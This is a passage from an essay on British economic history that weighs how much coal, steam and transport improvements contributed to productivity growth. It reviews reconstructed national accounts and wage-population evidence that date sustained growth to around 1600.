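The estimate for mining leaves out the original value of steam drainage, because collieries already had Newcomen engines by the 1740s and owners were judging the cost of deep coal with steam pumps available. The published article extends the series back to 1700 and still credits demand more than technology. But rents could also have been low because owners expected engineers to keep making deep mining cheaper. Such owners would have leased their coal for little even if mining it with the technology of the day would have been very expensive. The simulation rules this out by assuming that owners expected no technical progress.

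An industry's contribution to national productivity growth is roughly its share of the economy times its own productivity growth. Coal mining averaged 1.6% of national output between 1760 and 1869, so its productivity growth of 0.10% a year added less than 0.002 percentage points to national productivity growth. Cotton added about 0.20 points, over a hundred times as much. Clark and Jacks attribute the rise in coal output to growing population and incomes, new methods of smelting iron, lower taxes, and cheaper transport. The inflation-adjusted price of a ton of coal in London fell from about 36 shillings in the 1740s to 21 in the 1860s, even though the price at Newcastle rose.

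### The cost of moving coal

Allen accepts that mining productivity hardly grew but argues that customers cared about the price of coal delivered to their door. In 1695, coal in the Hertfordshire town of Hitchin cost 54 shillings a ton, more than ten times the Newcastle price.

To estimate the cost of transport, he collected coal prices from towns across England for about 1695, 1795 and 1842. He worked out how far each town's coal had travelled by sea, river, canal and road, and estimated the cost per kilometre that best explained the differences in price. Distance and a few local factors, such as taxes in London, accounted for at least 86% of the variation in each period.

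The charge for carting coal by road fell from 0.225 to 0.184 shillings per ton-kilometre between 1695 and 1842. Over the same period the cost of horses, labour and other inputs nearly doubled, so hauliers became about 2.4 times as productive. Productivity at sea rose more, by a factor of 3.75.

Canals need a different method, since there were hardly any in 1695. Allen calculated their *social saving*, which is the extra cost of doing the same job by the next-best method. Moving England's coal in 1842 cost about £5.9 million. If wagons had carried the coal that went by canal, the total would have been £7.7 million, so the social saving was about £1.7 million (the totals differ by £1.8 million because of rounding).

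Across all forms of transport, productivity in moving coal grew by 0.7% a year from 1695 to 1842. Most of the growth came after 1795, when the rate rose from about 0.3% a year to 1.7%. Road haulage contributed 42% of the total gain, sea transport 36%, canals 16% and rivers 6%.

These gains restore some of coal's importance, but they give little support to the idea that coal and steam drove each other. Horses pulled the wagons and canal boats, and the ships that carried coal along the coast used sails. Coal became cheaper for most customers before railways carried much of it, mainly because roads, wagons, ships and canals improved.

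Allen also found that a cartel of north-eastern mine owners added about 3.2 shillings to the price of each ton sent to London in 1795 and 6.6 shillings in 1842. Clark and Jacks treat the Newcastle price as a measure of cost, so a growing markup would look like falling productivity in their index. However, the cartel's agreement began in 1770 and was near its end in 1842, so it should have little effect on a comparison between the 1740s and the 1860s.

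### England without coal

Clark and Jacks also asked what would have happened if England had had no coal of its own. If the same coal had lain in Ireland or the Netherlands, English landowners would have lost rents worth 0.1% to 0.2% of national income. If every ton had also had to be shipped as far as from Newcastle to London, the extra cost to customers would have been about 3.9% of national output. This loss would have been small compared with the growth over the period.

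A Europe with no coal at all is much harder to assess. By the 1860s English households burned about 22 million tons of coal a year. Growing enough firewood to replace it would have taken 25 million acres, almost all of England's farmland. Clark and Jacks therefore consider wood imported from the Baltic and Canada. They estimate that it would have roughly doubled the cost of household fuel, a loss of at most 2% of national output. Replacing industry's coal as well would have cost at least another 4%, although they expect that industries such as iron would have moved abroad instead.

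This calculation assumes that the forests could have supplied the wood without a large rise in price. Clark and Jacks estimate that the entire wood harvest of the Baltic region and eastern Canada in about 2000 held as much energy as 109 million tons of coal, about what British mines produced in 1870. Replacing household coal would have taken about a fifth of that harvest. Replacing all of Britain's coal would have taken the whole harvest, and the wood would have had to be cut with axes and carried largely in sailing ships. Clark and Jacks acknowledge that rising demand would probably have raised the price of wood, and call their conclusion about this case "no more than an interesting suggestion".

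Soft Machines objects that the England of the 1860s could afford to import fuel because coal had already helped make it rich. A poorer England in 1700 would have found it much harder to pay for Baltic firewood. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks that people without coal would have turned to water and wind power, and that inventiveness mattered more than fuel. Water could have driven many cotton mills but could not have supplied the heat for brick kilns.

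### Social savings and growth accounting for steam

In 1978 the historian Nick von Tunzelmann calculated the social saving of the steam engine, meaning how much more it would have cost in 1800 to get the same power from water wheels, horses and windmills. He put it at about 0.2% of national income, with roughly half of that coming from Watt's improvements to Newcomen's engine.

A social saving calculation holds the amount of work fixed. This tends to exaggerate the benefit, because people who had to use horses would have pumped less water and ground less corn. But it leaves out anything steam made possible elsewhere, such as new industries or skills. It also works badly where steam had no real substitute, as in a mine too deep for horses and too far from a stream.

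A social saving describes a single year. To measure how much steam added to growth over time, Crafts used growth accounting, in which economists divide growth in labour productivity (here, output per worker) into two parts:

growth in output per worker = capital's share of income × growth in capital per worker + growth in total factor productivity.

The formula weights capital by its share of income because, in a competitive market, its owners earn roughly what it adds to output. Crafts separated out steam's part of each term. One part is the growth in steam engines, railways and steamships per worker, weighted by the income they earned. The other is the productivity gain from producing power and transport more cheaply, weighted by steam's place in the economy. His results, in percentage points a year, are:

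| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam raised output per worker by about 1% between 1760 and 1830, about 13% between 1830 and 1870, and another 13% by 1910. Output per worker grew from all sources by a little under 0.4% a year in the sixty years after 1770, so steam accounted for about 4% of that growth.

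The early figures are so low mainly because steam was a small part of the economy. Steam engines made up about 1.5% of the capital stock in 1830. If capital earned a third of national income, steam engines earned about 0.5% of it. Steam power per worker grew by roughly 4% a year from 1800 to 1830, so steam added about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth (0.5% of 4%). Even if official records missed half the horsepower, the contribution before 1830 would still be a few hundredths of a point.

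Crafts (2002) also found that steam's effect was small and slow compared with that of later technologies. Technological change as a whole explained all of the acceleration in labour productivity in his accounts, but steam was one invention among many, and a minor one in its first century. Crafts (2019) found from revised national accounts that productivity grew more slowly during the Industrial Revolution than earlier estimates suggested, which leaves less growth for any technology to explain.

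### Why steam took more than a century

Newcomen's engine was in use by 1712, but steam added less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth until after 1830. For decades the engine was useful mainly for pumping, especially in mines, because its jerky stroke was poorly suited to driving machinery. Most of the economy therefore had little use for it. Watt's rotary engines of the 1780s were better at driving machinery, but factory owners still had to decide whether steam was worth the price.

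Crafts puts the yearly cost of one steam horsepower at about £33 in 1760 and £20 in both 1800 and 1830. It then fell to £13 by 1850 and £8 by 1870, as high-pressure engines spread from Cornwall to the rest of industry. Meanwhile, water power was good enough for many mills.

Railways contributed the most between 1830 and 1870. In the table, they account for 0.16 of the 0.20 points in 1830–50 and 0.26 of the 0.41 points in 1850–70. Railways needed better engines, but companies also had to raise capital, buy land, and lay thousands of miles of track. Steamships came later still, because a ship had to carry its own coal, and an engine that burned too much left little room for cargo.

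In 1830, 118 years after the engine near Dudley, someone measuring steam in this way would have found that it had added almost nothing to growth. This is a reason not to read too much into AI's small measured effect so far, although technologies that never become important also have small effects at first.

### Heat before steam

Crafts's accounts cover steam engines, but most coal before 1800 was burned for other purposes. Soft Machines cites an estimate from the energy scholar Vaclav Smil that steam engines used only about a tenth of England's coal in 1800. The figure is second-hand but plausible. At 20 lb of coal per horsepower-hour, Britain's 35,000 steam horsepower would have burned about 18% of the country's coal if the engines had run continuously. A tenth would mean the average engine ran a little over half the time.

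The rest of the coal supplied heat. Homes, breweries and brick kilns burned it, and so did potters and glassmakers. Saltmakers used it to evaporate brine, and lime burners used it to make mortar for the growing towns. Many of these trades were large and growing by the late seventeenth century. They needed fuel in bulk and could use coal from shallow pits.

This supports Wrigley's view that coal was important but weakens the more familiar story in which coal and steam drove each other from the start.

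### Cities near coalfields

If coal mattered to the wider economy, places near it should have grown faster once people had the technology to use it. *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) tested this by comparing the growth of European cities at different distances from coalfields. The Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal in the industrial revolution* describes a later version of the study, which covers 2,180 cities between 1300 and 1900, as the most comprehensive study of coal's role to date.

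Distance to a working coalfield could be misleading, because people may have looked harder for coal near cities that were already growing. Fernihough and O'Rourke therefore also used distance to rocks from the Carboniferous, the geological period in which much of Europe's coal formed. Coal is more likely to be found where these rocks are, and their location doesn't depend on city growth.

Fernihough and O'Rourke found that being near coal strongly affected the size of cities from 1800 onwards, which fits the timing of the spread of coal-using technology. They calculated that coal explained at least 60% of the growth in Europe's city populations between 1750 and 1900. This result covers heat, steam and everything else that coal made cheaper in a city.

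But the 60% does not mean that Europe's economy would have been 60% smaller without coal. Some cities near coalfields grew because workers and factories moved in from elsewhere, and comparing them with distant cities counts this movement as growth. If a foundry moves from a town without coal to one with it, the gap between the towns widens even if the country makes no more iron. City size is also an imperfect measure of income, since people could crowd into a coal town without becoming much richer. The study is good evidence that coal shaped where Europe industrialised, but weaker evidence of how much richer coal made Europe.

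### Indispensable without growing more productive

Clark and Jacks's finding about mining and Wrigley's argument could both be right, because an industry can supply something essential for a century without becoming more productive. Soft Machines makes this point against Clark and Jacks, arguing that coal's effect on the productivity of other industries is what matters.

Suppose an input makes up 5% of an economy's costs. The loss from having less of it can vary widely, depending on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace it with other inputs.

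| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost with 10% less of the input | Output lost with 90% less |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy to replace) | 0.5% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 0.6% | 31% |

An input's share of costs gives a nearly correct estimate of how a small change in that input affects output, whether or not the input is easy to replace, but it can be badly misleading for a large change. Growth accounting uses these shares, so it is well suited to measuring what each year's extra steam power added. It cannot measure what Britain would have lost without coal. Clark and Jacks address that question by pricing Baltic firewood, but their answer depends on how much the price of wood would have risen as Britain bought more of it.

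Even if coal was indispensable, the feedback loop needed more than a growing supply of it. If mining productivity stays the same, twice as much coal takes about twice as many miners, pit props and engines. The mines can then keep up with a growing economy as long as there are enough workers and seams, but they don't make it grow faster. For growth in output per head to speed up, the industries that used coal had to get more out of it, or the cost of delivering it had to fall. Both happened, but most of the improvement took place outside the mines.

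## Reconstructed national accounts: when British growth became sustained

Dating the start of sustained growth requires figures for everything Britain produced, because steam and coal mining were too small a part of the economy for their records to be enough. Governments in western Europe began to publish national accounts only around the Second World War, so historians have built their own for earlier centuries from tax receipts, farm accounts and church records. Their date for the start of sustained growth has changed a good deal since 1960, partly because they found new records but largely because they changed how they add up the parts of the economy.

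### Building accounts from old records

Economists can measure total output by adding up what producers make, what people earn or what they spend. With perfect records the three totals would match. Most historians measure British output before 1870 by adding up production, and *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, 2020) explains how.

Economic historians estimate crop output by multiplying the area under each crop by its yield per acre. Around 1700, English farmers sowed about 2 million acres of wheat and harvested roughly 14.4 bushels per acre after setting aside seed, for a total of about 29 million bushels. The yields come from samples of medieval estate managers' accounts, church officials' lists of the goods of farmers who died between the mid-sixteenth and mid-eighteenth centuries, and later farmers' account books.

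Records of industrial output are patchier, so historians often use substitutes. They estimate iron output from a list of blast furnaces and their capacities, tin from the duty that producers paid, and printing from the number of titles in library catalogues. They also assume that housing and domestic service grew exactly as fast as the population before 1700. These two made up about 47% of services around 1700, and services made up about 34% of total output, so the estimates would miss any growth per head in about a sixth of the economy.

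Historians then combine the sectors, weighting each by its share of the value of total output. To get the weights, they start with a detailed table of the economy in 1841 and project it backwards using output and prices. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010), in *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, estimate that industry grew by 2.18% a year between 1780 and 1801. Industry had a weight of about 32%, so it contributed 0.70 percentage points of the 1.54% total annual growth.

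Errors in such estimates can be large compared with the growth being measured. Charles Feinstein, who built Britain's accounts for the years after 1855, graded his figures by reliability, and a "good" estimate could be wrong by 5% to 15%. If the estimates of output per head for 1700 and 1760 each have a margin of 10%, and their errors are unrelated, the margin on yearly growth between those dates is about 0.24 percentage points. The usual estimate of that growth is only about 0.3%.

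### How the weight of cotton changes the total

In 1955 the German economist Walther Hoffmann published an index of British industrial output that overstated its growth. His series covered only 56% of industry. He scaled up the weights of the industries he had to represent the rest, in effect assuming that the missing industries had grown at the same rate. But his sample included cotton and iron, which grew far faster than other industries.

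Suppose, for example, that cotton makes up 10% of industry and grows by 5% a year, while everything else grows by 1%. A historian has figures for cotton and for other industries that make up 46% of the total, but none for the remaining 44%. Scaling up the sample proportionally to represent all of industry raises cotton's weight from 10% to 10/56, or 17.9%.

| | Correct weights | Scaled-up weights |
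|---|---|---|
| Cotton's weight at the start | 10% | 17.9% |
| Growth in the first year | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Output after 50 years (start = 100) | 263 | 340 |
| Average yearly growth | 1.95% | 2.48% |

The economic historians Knick Harley and Nicholas Crafts spotted the mistake independently. They left cotton and iron at their true weights and scaled up only the other industries.

The choice of prices also affects measured growth. Suppose that over the same fifty years machines cut the price of cotton goods by three-quarters relative to other goods. At the new prices, cotton's starting output is worth 2.5 instead of 10, and industry grows by 1.3% a year instead of 1.95%. Both figures are correct, but they value output at different prices. Broadberry and his co-authors reduce the problem by updating their weights roughly every fifty years and linking the results into a chain.

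### From take-off to gradual acceleration

In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), the American economic historian Walt Rostow argued that economies "take off" into self-sustaining growth within two or three decades. In his account, investment rises from 5% of national income or less to over 10%, and one or more fast-growing industries spur growth in others. He dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802 and identified cotton as the leading industry.

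Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the first full set of British accounts for the period in 1962. They found that investment rose more slowly than Rostow thought, but growth still accelerated sharply in their figures. They estimated that output per head did not grow between 1760 and 1780, then grew by more than 1% a year.

Harley's new industrial index of 1982 and Crafts's revised accounts of 1983 and 1985 removed most of that acceleration. Crafts revised the estimates for farming and services as well as industry. Deane and Cole had assumed that corn consumption per person stayed constant throughout the eighteenth century, but Crafts let consumption vary with incomes and prices. Later work using this approach assumes that a 10% rise in income raises food consumption by about 5%, and that a 10% rise in the price of food lowers it by about 6%. For the early nineteenth century, Deane and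 Cole had estimated trade and transport by dividing incomes by a general price index, which produced implausibly fast growth. Crafts assumed instead that commerce grew in line with national income.

The table shows annual growth in output per head, in per cent. The Deane and Cole column uses Crafts's later restatement of their figures. The Crafts and Harley column is the growth in total output they published in 1992, minus population growth. The last two columns use the preliminary 2010 estimates, the first measuring growth between single years and the second between ten-year averages.

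| Period | Deane and Cole | Crafts (1985) | Crafts and Harley | Broadberry and colleagues, single years | Broadberry and colleagues, ten-year averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–60 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 1760–80 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.08 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1801–30 | 1.61 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 1830–70 | – | – | – | 1.22 | 1.20 |

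If growth was slower, Britain must also have started richer, because, as *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* points out, estimates of the economy's size in the mid-nineteenth century have hardly changed since Deane and Cole. Output per head doubled between 1780 and 1831 at Deane and Cole's growth rates, but rose by about a quarter at Crafts's, which makes the Britain of 1780 some 60% richer than Deane and Cole thought. Much of the growth they placed in the Industrial Revolution must therefore have happened earlier.

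Manufacturing can change dramatically while output per head rises gradually. On Crafts and Harley's figures, industrial output rose about fourteenfold between 1700 and 1861, while output per head only doubled. Investment also rose gradually, taking about seventy years to double as a share of output rather than the twenty Rostow had allowed. Crafts (2021) concludes in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* that recent research confirms a gradual acceleration rather than a take-off.

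### Extending the series to 1270

Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2015) estimated yearly output back to the thirteenth century in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, covering England alone before 1700 and Great Britain afterwards. They found that output per head doubled between 1270 and 1700.

Most of this growth came in two bursts. In the preliminary estimates, output per head grew by 0.73% a year between the 1340s and the 1400s, as plague reduced the population, and by 0.57% a year in the second half of the seventeenth century. For two hundred years in between, output per head fell slightly or barely changed. After 1700 growth slowed, but it continued while the population grew, which had not happened before on any scale. From then on, it meets Kuznets's test of rising output and rising population. Few people would have noticed it, since at 0.2% a year output per head rises by about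 6% in thirty years.

When growth is this slow, the choice of end years greatly affects the measured rate. In the table, growth in 1801–30 is 0.25% a year between single years and 0.42% between ten-year averages. A bad harvest or a wartime slump in the final year can reduce a generation's measured growth by nearly half. The ten-year averages are a better guide. They show that growth was slower between 1801 and 1830 than in the previous two decades, and rose above 1% a year only after 1830.

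### Berg and Hudson, Temin, and the replies

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected to the gradual view in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992). They argued that national averages obscure how industry transformed whole districts in Lancashire and the West Riding of Yorkshire while much of southern England stagnated. They also rejected the division between a small modern sector and a large traditional one, since metalworkers, potters and many others changed their tools, products and organisation without building factories. The accounts also leave out much of the work of women and children, and new or better goods are hard to value.

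The regional point is right, but it does not affect the national total, which already includes Lancashire. Unrecorded work and quality improvements could affect it, but they would have to be very large. If the accounts leave out activity worth a tenth of output, that activity would have to grow over 7 percentage points a year faster than everything else to raise Crafts's growth rate for 1780–1801 to Deane and Cole's. Some of the correction would also lower estimated growth. When cotton mills replaced women who spun at home, production moved from work the accounts partly missed to an industry they measured well, which makes growth look faster than it was.

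Crafts and Harley replied later the same year with a revised index that still supported their main result. They agreed that Britain's economy had changed profoundly, citing how few of its workers remained in farming, but argued that rapid progress in a few industries could not quickly raise the national average. In a separate dispute about cotton prices, Javier Cuenca Esteban argued in 1994 that industry had grown faster than Crafts and Harley estimated, and they rejected his prices the next year.

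In 1997, Peter Temin tested their view against British trade data. If only cotton, iron and a few other industries had become more productive, their success should have raised British costs and made other British manufactures uncompetitive. Britain would then have imported those other goods, but it exported a wide range of them, including hardware and haberdashery. Temin concluded that productivity had improved across much of manufacturing.

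In 2000 Crafts and Harley answered Temin with a simulation of the British economy and its trade. In their model, farmland is fixed, so each extra farm worker adds less food than the last. As the population grows, Britain has to import food and pay for it with exports, some of which come from industries that have made little progress. The simulation shows that Temin's evidence is compatible with narrow progress, but it can't establish that progress was narrow, because the results depend on assumptions about how easily foreign buyers switched between British and other goods.

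The dispute matters for explaining what drove growth. If dozens of unrelated trades improved steadily, the cause would more likely have been something broad, such as better technical knowledge, than a feedback loop between coal, iron and engines. Both sides accept that output per head grew slowly before 1830.

### Clark's view of the centuries before 1800

Clark's income-based accounts add up wages, land rents and the earnings of capital, adjusted for prices. The resulting income series is roughly flat from the Middle Ages to 1800, apart from long swings and some slow growth after about 1600.

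Much of the disagreement with Broadberry's group is about how many days people worked. Employers usually recorded a wage per day, and Clark assumes the number of working days per year stayed the same. If a day's wage bought the same goods in 1450 and 1750, but labourers worked 200 days in 1450 and 300 in 1750, their real annual income rose by half, while a calculation with constant days would show no change.

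Broadberry considers Clark's series unreliable for this reason. He cites Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, who compared daily wages with the pay of workers on yearly contracts and found that the working year grew longer. Their comparison is good evidence, but it depends on both groups earning about the same per day. If yearly workers accepted lower daily pay in return for security, the estimate of days worked is too low, and a change in that discount over time would look like a change in days worked.

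Longer working years would explain why output per head rose while daily wages did not, but they would also mean that less of the growth came from higher productivity. If output per head doubled between 1270 and 1700 while people worked 50% more days, output per day rose by only a third, or about 0.07% a year. People can't keep adding working days, so this kind of growth has to end. The low productivity growth that Crafts found for the Industrial Revolution itself rests partly on new estimates of hours worked.

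Other evidence favours some growth before 1700. In the 2010 estimates, food supplies rose from about 1,530 kilocalories per person a day in the 1270s to 1,880 in the 1700s. That is an increase of only 23%, so if output per head doubled, most of the growth would have come from manufactures and services. Between 1550 and 1750, the typical value of goods listed at death in five English counties roughly doubled after adjusting for prices, from £11.31 to £22.35. The share of people living in towns of at least 10,000 rose from 4% in 1300 to 13% in 1700. These sources have their own bias, since the very poor rarely left an inventory, but together they are hard to reconcile with an economy that did not grow.

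The starting level of output per person is less certain. Broadberry and colleagues put the population at 4.8 million on the eve of the Black Death, while other historians have argued for 6 million. If total output was the same, the higher population would mean about 20% less output per person at the start and correspondingly more growth later. Broadberry and colleagues reply that the farmland and yields in their accounts could not have fed that many people.

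### When workers left farming

Occupations provide a check that does not depend on prices or weights. Patrick Wallis, Justin Colson and David Chilosi used apprenticeship and probate records to estimate how men in England and Wales earned their living between 1500 and 1800. The share working in agriculture changed little in Wales, but in England it fell quickly from the early seventeenth century, well before the factories, with a turning point around the middle of the century.

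Leigh Shaw-Taylor's group at Cambridge reached a similar conclusion from parish registers, wills and other records covering millions of people. They estimate that nearly two-thirds of English working men were in agriculture in 1600 and just over two-fifths in 1740. Many of the others made cloth, shoes, nails and other goods by hand, often at home.

Moving workers out of farming added little to output by itself. If a man in industry or services produced one and a half times as much as a farm worker, moving 22% of the workforce out of farming would raise average output by 9% over 140 years, or less than 0.1% a year. The shift matters more as evidence that farming became more productive. With 64% of men farming, 100 farmers fed about 156 workers and their families, and with 42% farming, they fed about 238. If diets stayed the same and the country did not rely on imported food, output per farm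 worker rose by about half, or 0.3% a year. England was a net exporter of grain in the early eighteenth century, so imports do not explain the change.

Broadberry finds that most of the shift of workers from farming to industry happened between 1522 and 1759, with little gain in industrial productivity. After 1759, output per industrial worker rose rapidly as machines and new methods spread. This timing affects how historians interpret the Industrial Revolution, because if the shift had come after 1760, much of industry's growth would have reflected only a larger workforce.

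Gaps in the evidence make the timing less certain. The records mostly list one occupation for each man, although many weavers also farmed a few acres, and they contain little about women, whose work in spinning was one of the country's largest industries. A man recorded as a weaver instead of a husbandman might have changed his main source of income while doing the same kinds of work over the year. Still, the two projects used partly different sources, and neither finds that the large move out of farming came only after steam power.

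### Earlier booms in China and Holland

The sociologist Jack Goldstone coined the term "efflorescence" in 2002 for a period in which population, trade and incomes rise together for a generation or more before levelling off. His examples include Song China and the Dutch Golden Age. Goldstone argued that eighteenth-century Britain was going through another efflorescence, and that its growth would also have levelled off if engineers had not applied steam power and experimental science to production.

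China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) was perhaps the richest large country of its time. Broadberry puts its output per head at about $1,000 in 1990 prices around the year 1000, compared with $723 for England in 1086. Its ironmasters smelted with coke seven centuries before Abraham Darby. But the estimates of Chinese output are sparse, and there are none for the years of Mongol rule that followed. Song China was clearly advanced, but it is unclear how fast its output per head grew or for how long.

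Holland is a harder case for anyone who thinks Britain came first, because its figures are much better.

| Year | Holland | England, then Great Britain from 1700 |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | $1,454 | $1,128 |
| 1570 | $1,432 | $1,172 |
| 1600 | $2,662 | $1,126 |
| 1650 | $2,691 | $978 |
| 1700 | $2,105 | $1,506 |
| 1800 | $2,408 | $2,140 |
| 1850 | – | $2,718 |

In these 2010 estimates, Holland's output per head fell slightly between 1500 and 1570, then rose by 86% over the next thirty years, or about 2% a year. This was faster than Britain's growth in 1830–70, and Britain did not reach Holland's 1600 level until about 1850. Rising productivity contributed to Holland's growth, along with trade and plunder. Broadberry and Wallis calculate that Holland's productivity rose by 0.64% a year between 1540 and 1620, compared with a British peak of 0.35% in 1831–73. Holland's productivity then fell sharply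 until 1665 and hardly grew for the rest of the period.

Holland was a small, highly urban province, so comparing it with the whole of Britain makes its growth look stronger. It still grew very fast for a generation, but the growth did not last. Fouquet and Broadberry (2015) found that several European economies grew for decades at a time before the Industrial Revolution and then stopped growing.

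The comparison with Holland shows that it is hard to tell whether growth is sustained until long after it begins. An observer in 1760 would have seen a century of modest growth in Britain, much slower than Holland's had been at its best. Britain became an exception because its growth continued and then sped up after 1830, long after Holland's had ended.

### Growing faster or shrinking less often

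Between 1348 and 1870, Italy had more spells of three or more years of growth than Britain, but it also had more spells of decline, and its output per head had no upward trend before the nineteenth century. Broadberry and Wallis see the same pattern today. Since 1950, the poorest countries have grown slightly faster than the richest in the years when they grew, but their output per head shrank in 37% of years, compared with 16% in the richest.

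The published version of their study (2025) has new figures for eighteenth-century Britain. In 1700–50, years of growth added 1.48 percentage points a year and years of decline subtracted 1.33, leaving net growth of 0.15% a year. In 1750–1800, the figures were 1.34 and 0.91, leaving 0.43%. Years of growth contributed slightly less in the second period, so the whole improvement came from milder declines.

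The economy's declining dependence on the harvest appears to explain little of the shift to sustained growth. Broadberry and Wallis recalculated growth for 1270–1348 as if farming had been as small a share of output as in 1841. Average growth rose only from 0.16% to 0.18% a year, because a smaller farm sector dampens good years as well as bad ones.

They also doubt that technology was the main cause. Faster technical progress should have raised growth in good years as well as bad ones. Since growth in good years did not rise, they look instead to institutions and political stability.

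However, the figures fit a simpler account, in which something raised growth a little in every year while the economy also became less volatile. Suppose that yearly growth follows a bell curve with an average of 0.15% and a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Years of growth then add 1.47 points to average growth and years of decline subtract 1.32. If the average rises to 0.43% and the standard deviation falls to 2.8, the contributions become about 1.35 and 0.92. These are almost exactly the published numbers. Technology could therefore have caused the rise in the average, and the smaller swings would have hidden its effect on the good years.

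Part of the calm may also come from better records. Random errors in yearly estimates create false booms and slumps, and these errors shrink as more sources survive. In an earlier version of the study, both contributions for 1700–50 were more than 0.8 points higher than in the published version, a difference larger than the change to be explained. The finding is more secure for the long comparison between countries, where Britain kept its gains while Italy visibly lost them.

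### How firm the dates are

Hardly anyone who works with these accounts still defends a take-off in the 1780s. Since 1985, the main production-based estimates have all put growth in output per head below 0.6% a year until about 1830. They all also put Britain's income in 1760 well above the medieval level and show that progress was uneven, with cotton and iron far ahead of most other industries.

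Researchers agree less about when the long rise began. Crafts and Mills's dates of 1663, 1707 and 1822 come from the 2015 series, which they accepted as reliable. They chose the years by eye, guided by the historical account that came with the data, and then checked that nearby years fitted less well. When they let the trend change gradually instead, the uncertainty became so large that no difference in growth between periods was statistically significant. They considered this too pessimistic, because it would leave even Victorian growth in doubt. They also cite a study that allowed two breaks in the long series and placed them in 1582 and 1853. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson used wages and population instead, and dated the start of productivity growth to 1600.

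Estimates of later growth depend less on such choices. Growth above 1% a year after about 1830 appears in both the yearly data and the ten-year averages, and by then the government was counting people, trade and some of industry directly. Evidence for the seventeenth-century acceleration depends on samples of farm inventories, proxies for service output and disputed estimates of the length of the working year. Occupational records from outside the accounts support it by showing that the economy was changing, but they can't establish how fast output per head was growing.

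## Wages, population and land rents: how the economy stopped depending on land

Historians can also infer productivity growth from wages and population, without estimating total output. If land is fixed and methods of production don't improve, more workers means lower wages. So if a country's population grows while wages hold steady, it must be getting more from the same land and labour. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) apply this reasoning to England between 1250 and 1870. They find that productivity began to grow around 1600, and that growth sped up during the Industrial Revolution largely because production came to depend less on land.

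### From 1300 to 1630 and back to the start

Bouscasse and colleagues plot England's real wage (the wage adjusted for prices) against its population for each decade. Between 1250 and 1300 the population grew and wages fell. Plagues then halved the population by 1450, and wages rose steeply. Over the next 150 years the population recovered and wages fell again. By 1630 England had nearly the same population and real wage as in 1300.

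If productivity had grown in the three centuries before 1630, English wages would have been higher in 1630 than they had been earlier at the same population. Instead, wages and population seem to have stayed on a single curve throughout that period. During the seventeenth century, wages rose above the level that curve would predict for the size of the population.

The wage data are Clark's series for unskilled building workers, who were freer to choose their employers than unfree peasants. The population figures after 1540 come from Wrigley and colleagues. For earlier years, Bouscasse and colleagues start from the village and manor records that Clark collected. They could not use his finished population series because he built it by assuming that productivity did not grow between 1520 and 1540.

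### The wage equation and the Black Death

The simplest version of their model has two inputs, land (Z) and labour (L). Output is A × Z^α × L^(1−α), where A is productivity. Employers hire workers until the last one adds just enough output to cover the wage. In logarithms, this gives

w = φ + a − αl

Here w is the real daily wage, l is the amount of labour, assumed to be proportional to the population, and a is productivity. The constant φ reflects the fixed amount of land. The land elasticity, α, is the percentage by which output rises when the amount of land rises by 1%. In this version it is also the percentage by which wages fall when the workforce grows by 1%.

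Anyone who knows wages, population and α can work out how productivity changed. If α is 0.7 and the population doubles while wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by 62%, since 2^0.7 is 1.62.

Estimating α is harder because wages and population affect each other. Higher wages may lead people to marry earlier and have more children. The Black Death avoids this problem because changes in wages did not cause the plague. Bouscasse and colleagues compare the 1340s with the 1360s and divide the rise in log wages by the fall in log population. They skip the 1350s because the Statute of Labourers of 1351 tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level.

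The estimated slope is 0.70, so losing a third of the population raises wages by about a third. This estimate is reliable only if nothing else moved wages much in those twenty years. As a check, they estimated the slope from the whole period, using a model in which population responds to income, and their productivity estimates hardly changed.

### Growth before and after 1800

The model allows the growth rate of productivity to change once between 1550 and 1800, at the date that best fits the data, and again in 1810. The table gives productivity growth per decade in three versions of the model.

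| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital, constant elasticities | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, elasticities change after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Adding capital lowers the estimates because better-equipped workers earn more even if productivity stays the same. The last row contains the preferred estimates, with 95% ranges of 1% to 4% for the middle period and 3% to 8% for the last period. At 2% a decade, productivity doubles in about 350 years, and at 5%, in about 140.

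All three versions point to 1600 as the most likely start, but the date is uncertain. The simplest version gives a 59% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680. The estimated growth rates have changed more than the date as the work progressed. Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) quotes the abstract of an early draft, which put growth at 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson's 2022 slides for *When Did Growth Begin?* gave 3% from 1600 and 4% from 1760, while their 2023 draft gave 3% until 1760 and 6% from 1770.

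If growth began around 1600, neither Newcomen's engine, which came a century later, nor the Glorious Revolution of 1688 can have started it. Some economists credit that revolution, which strengthened Parliament against the Crown, with making property secure enough for growth. Bouscasse and colleagues list possible causes closer to 1600, including printing, the Reformation and overseas trade, but do not test them. Robinson (2023), in *Discussion of "When did Growth Begin?"*, replies that 1688 was one step in a long political change that began under the Tudors. He finds the rise in productivity puzzling because it came before the best-known farming improvements and during a cold period that should have hurt harvests.

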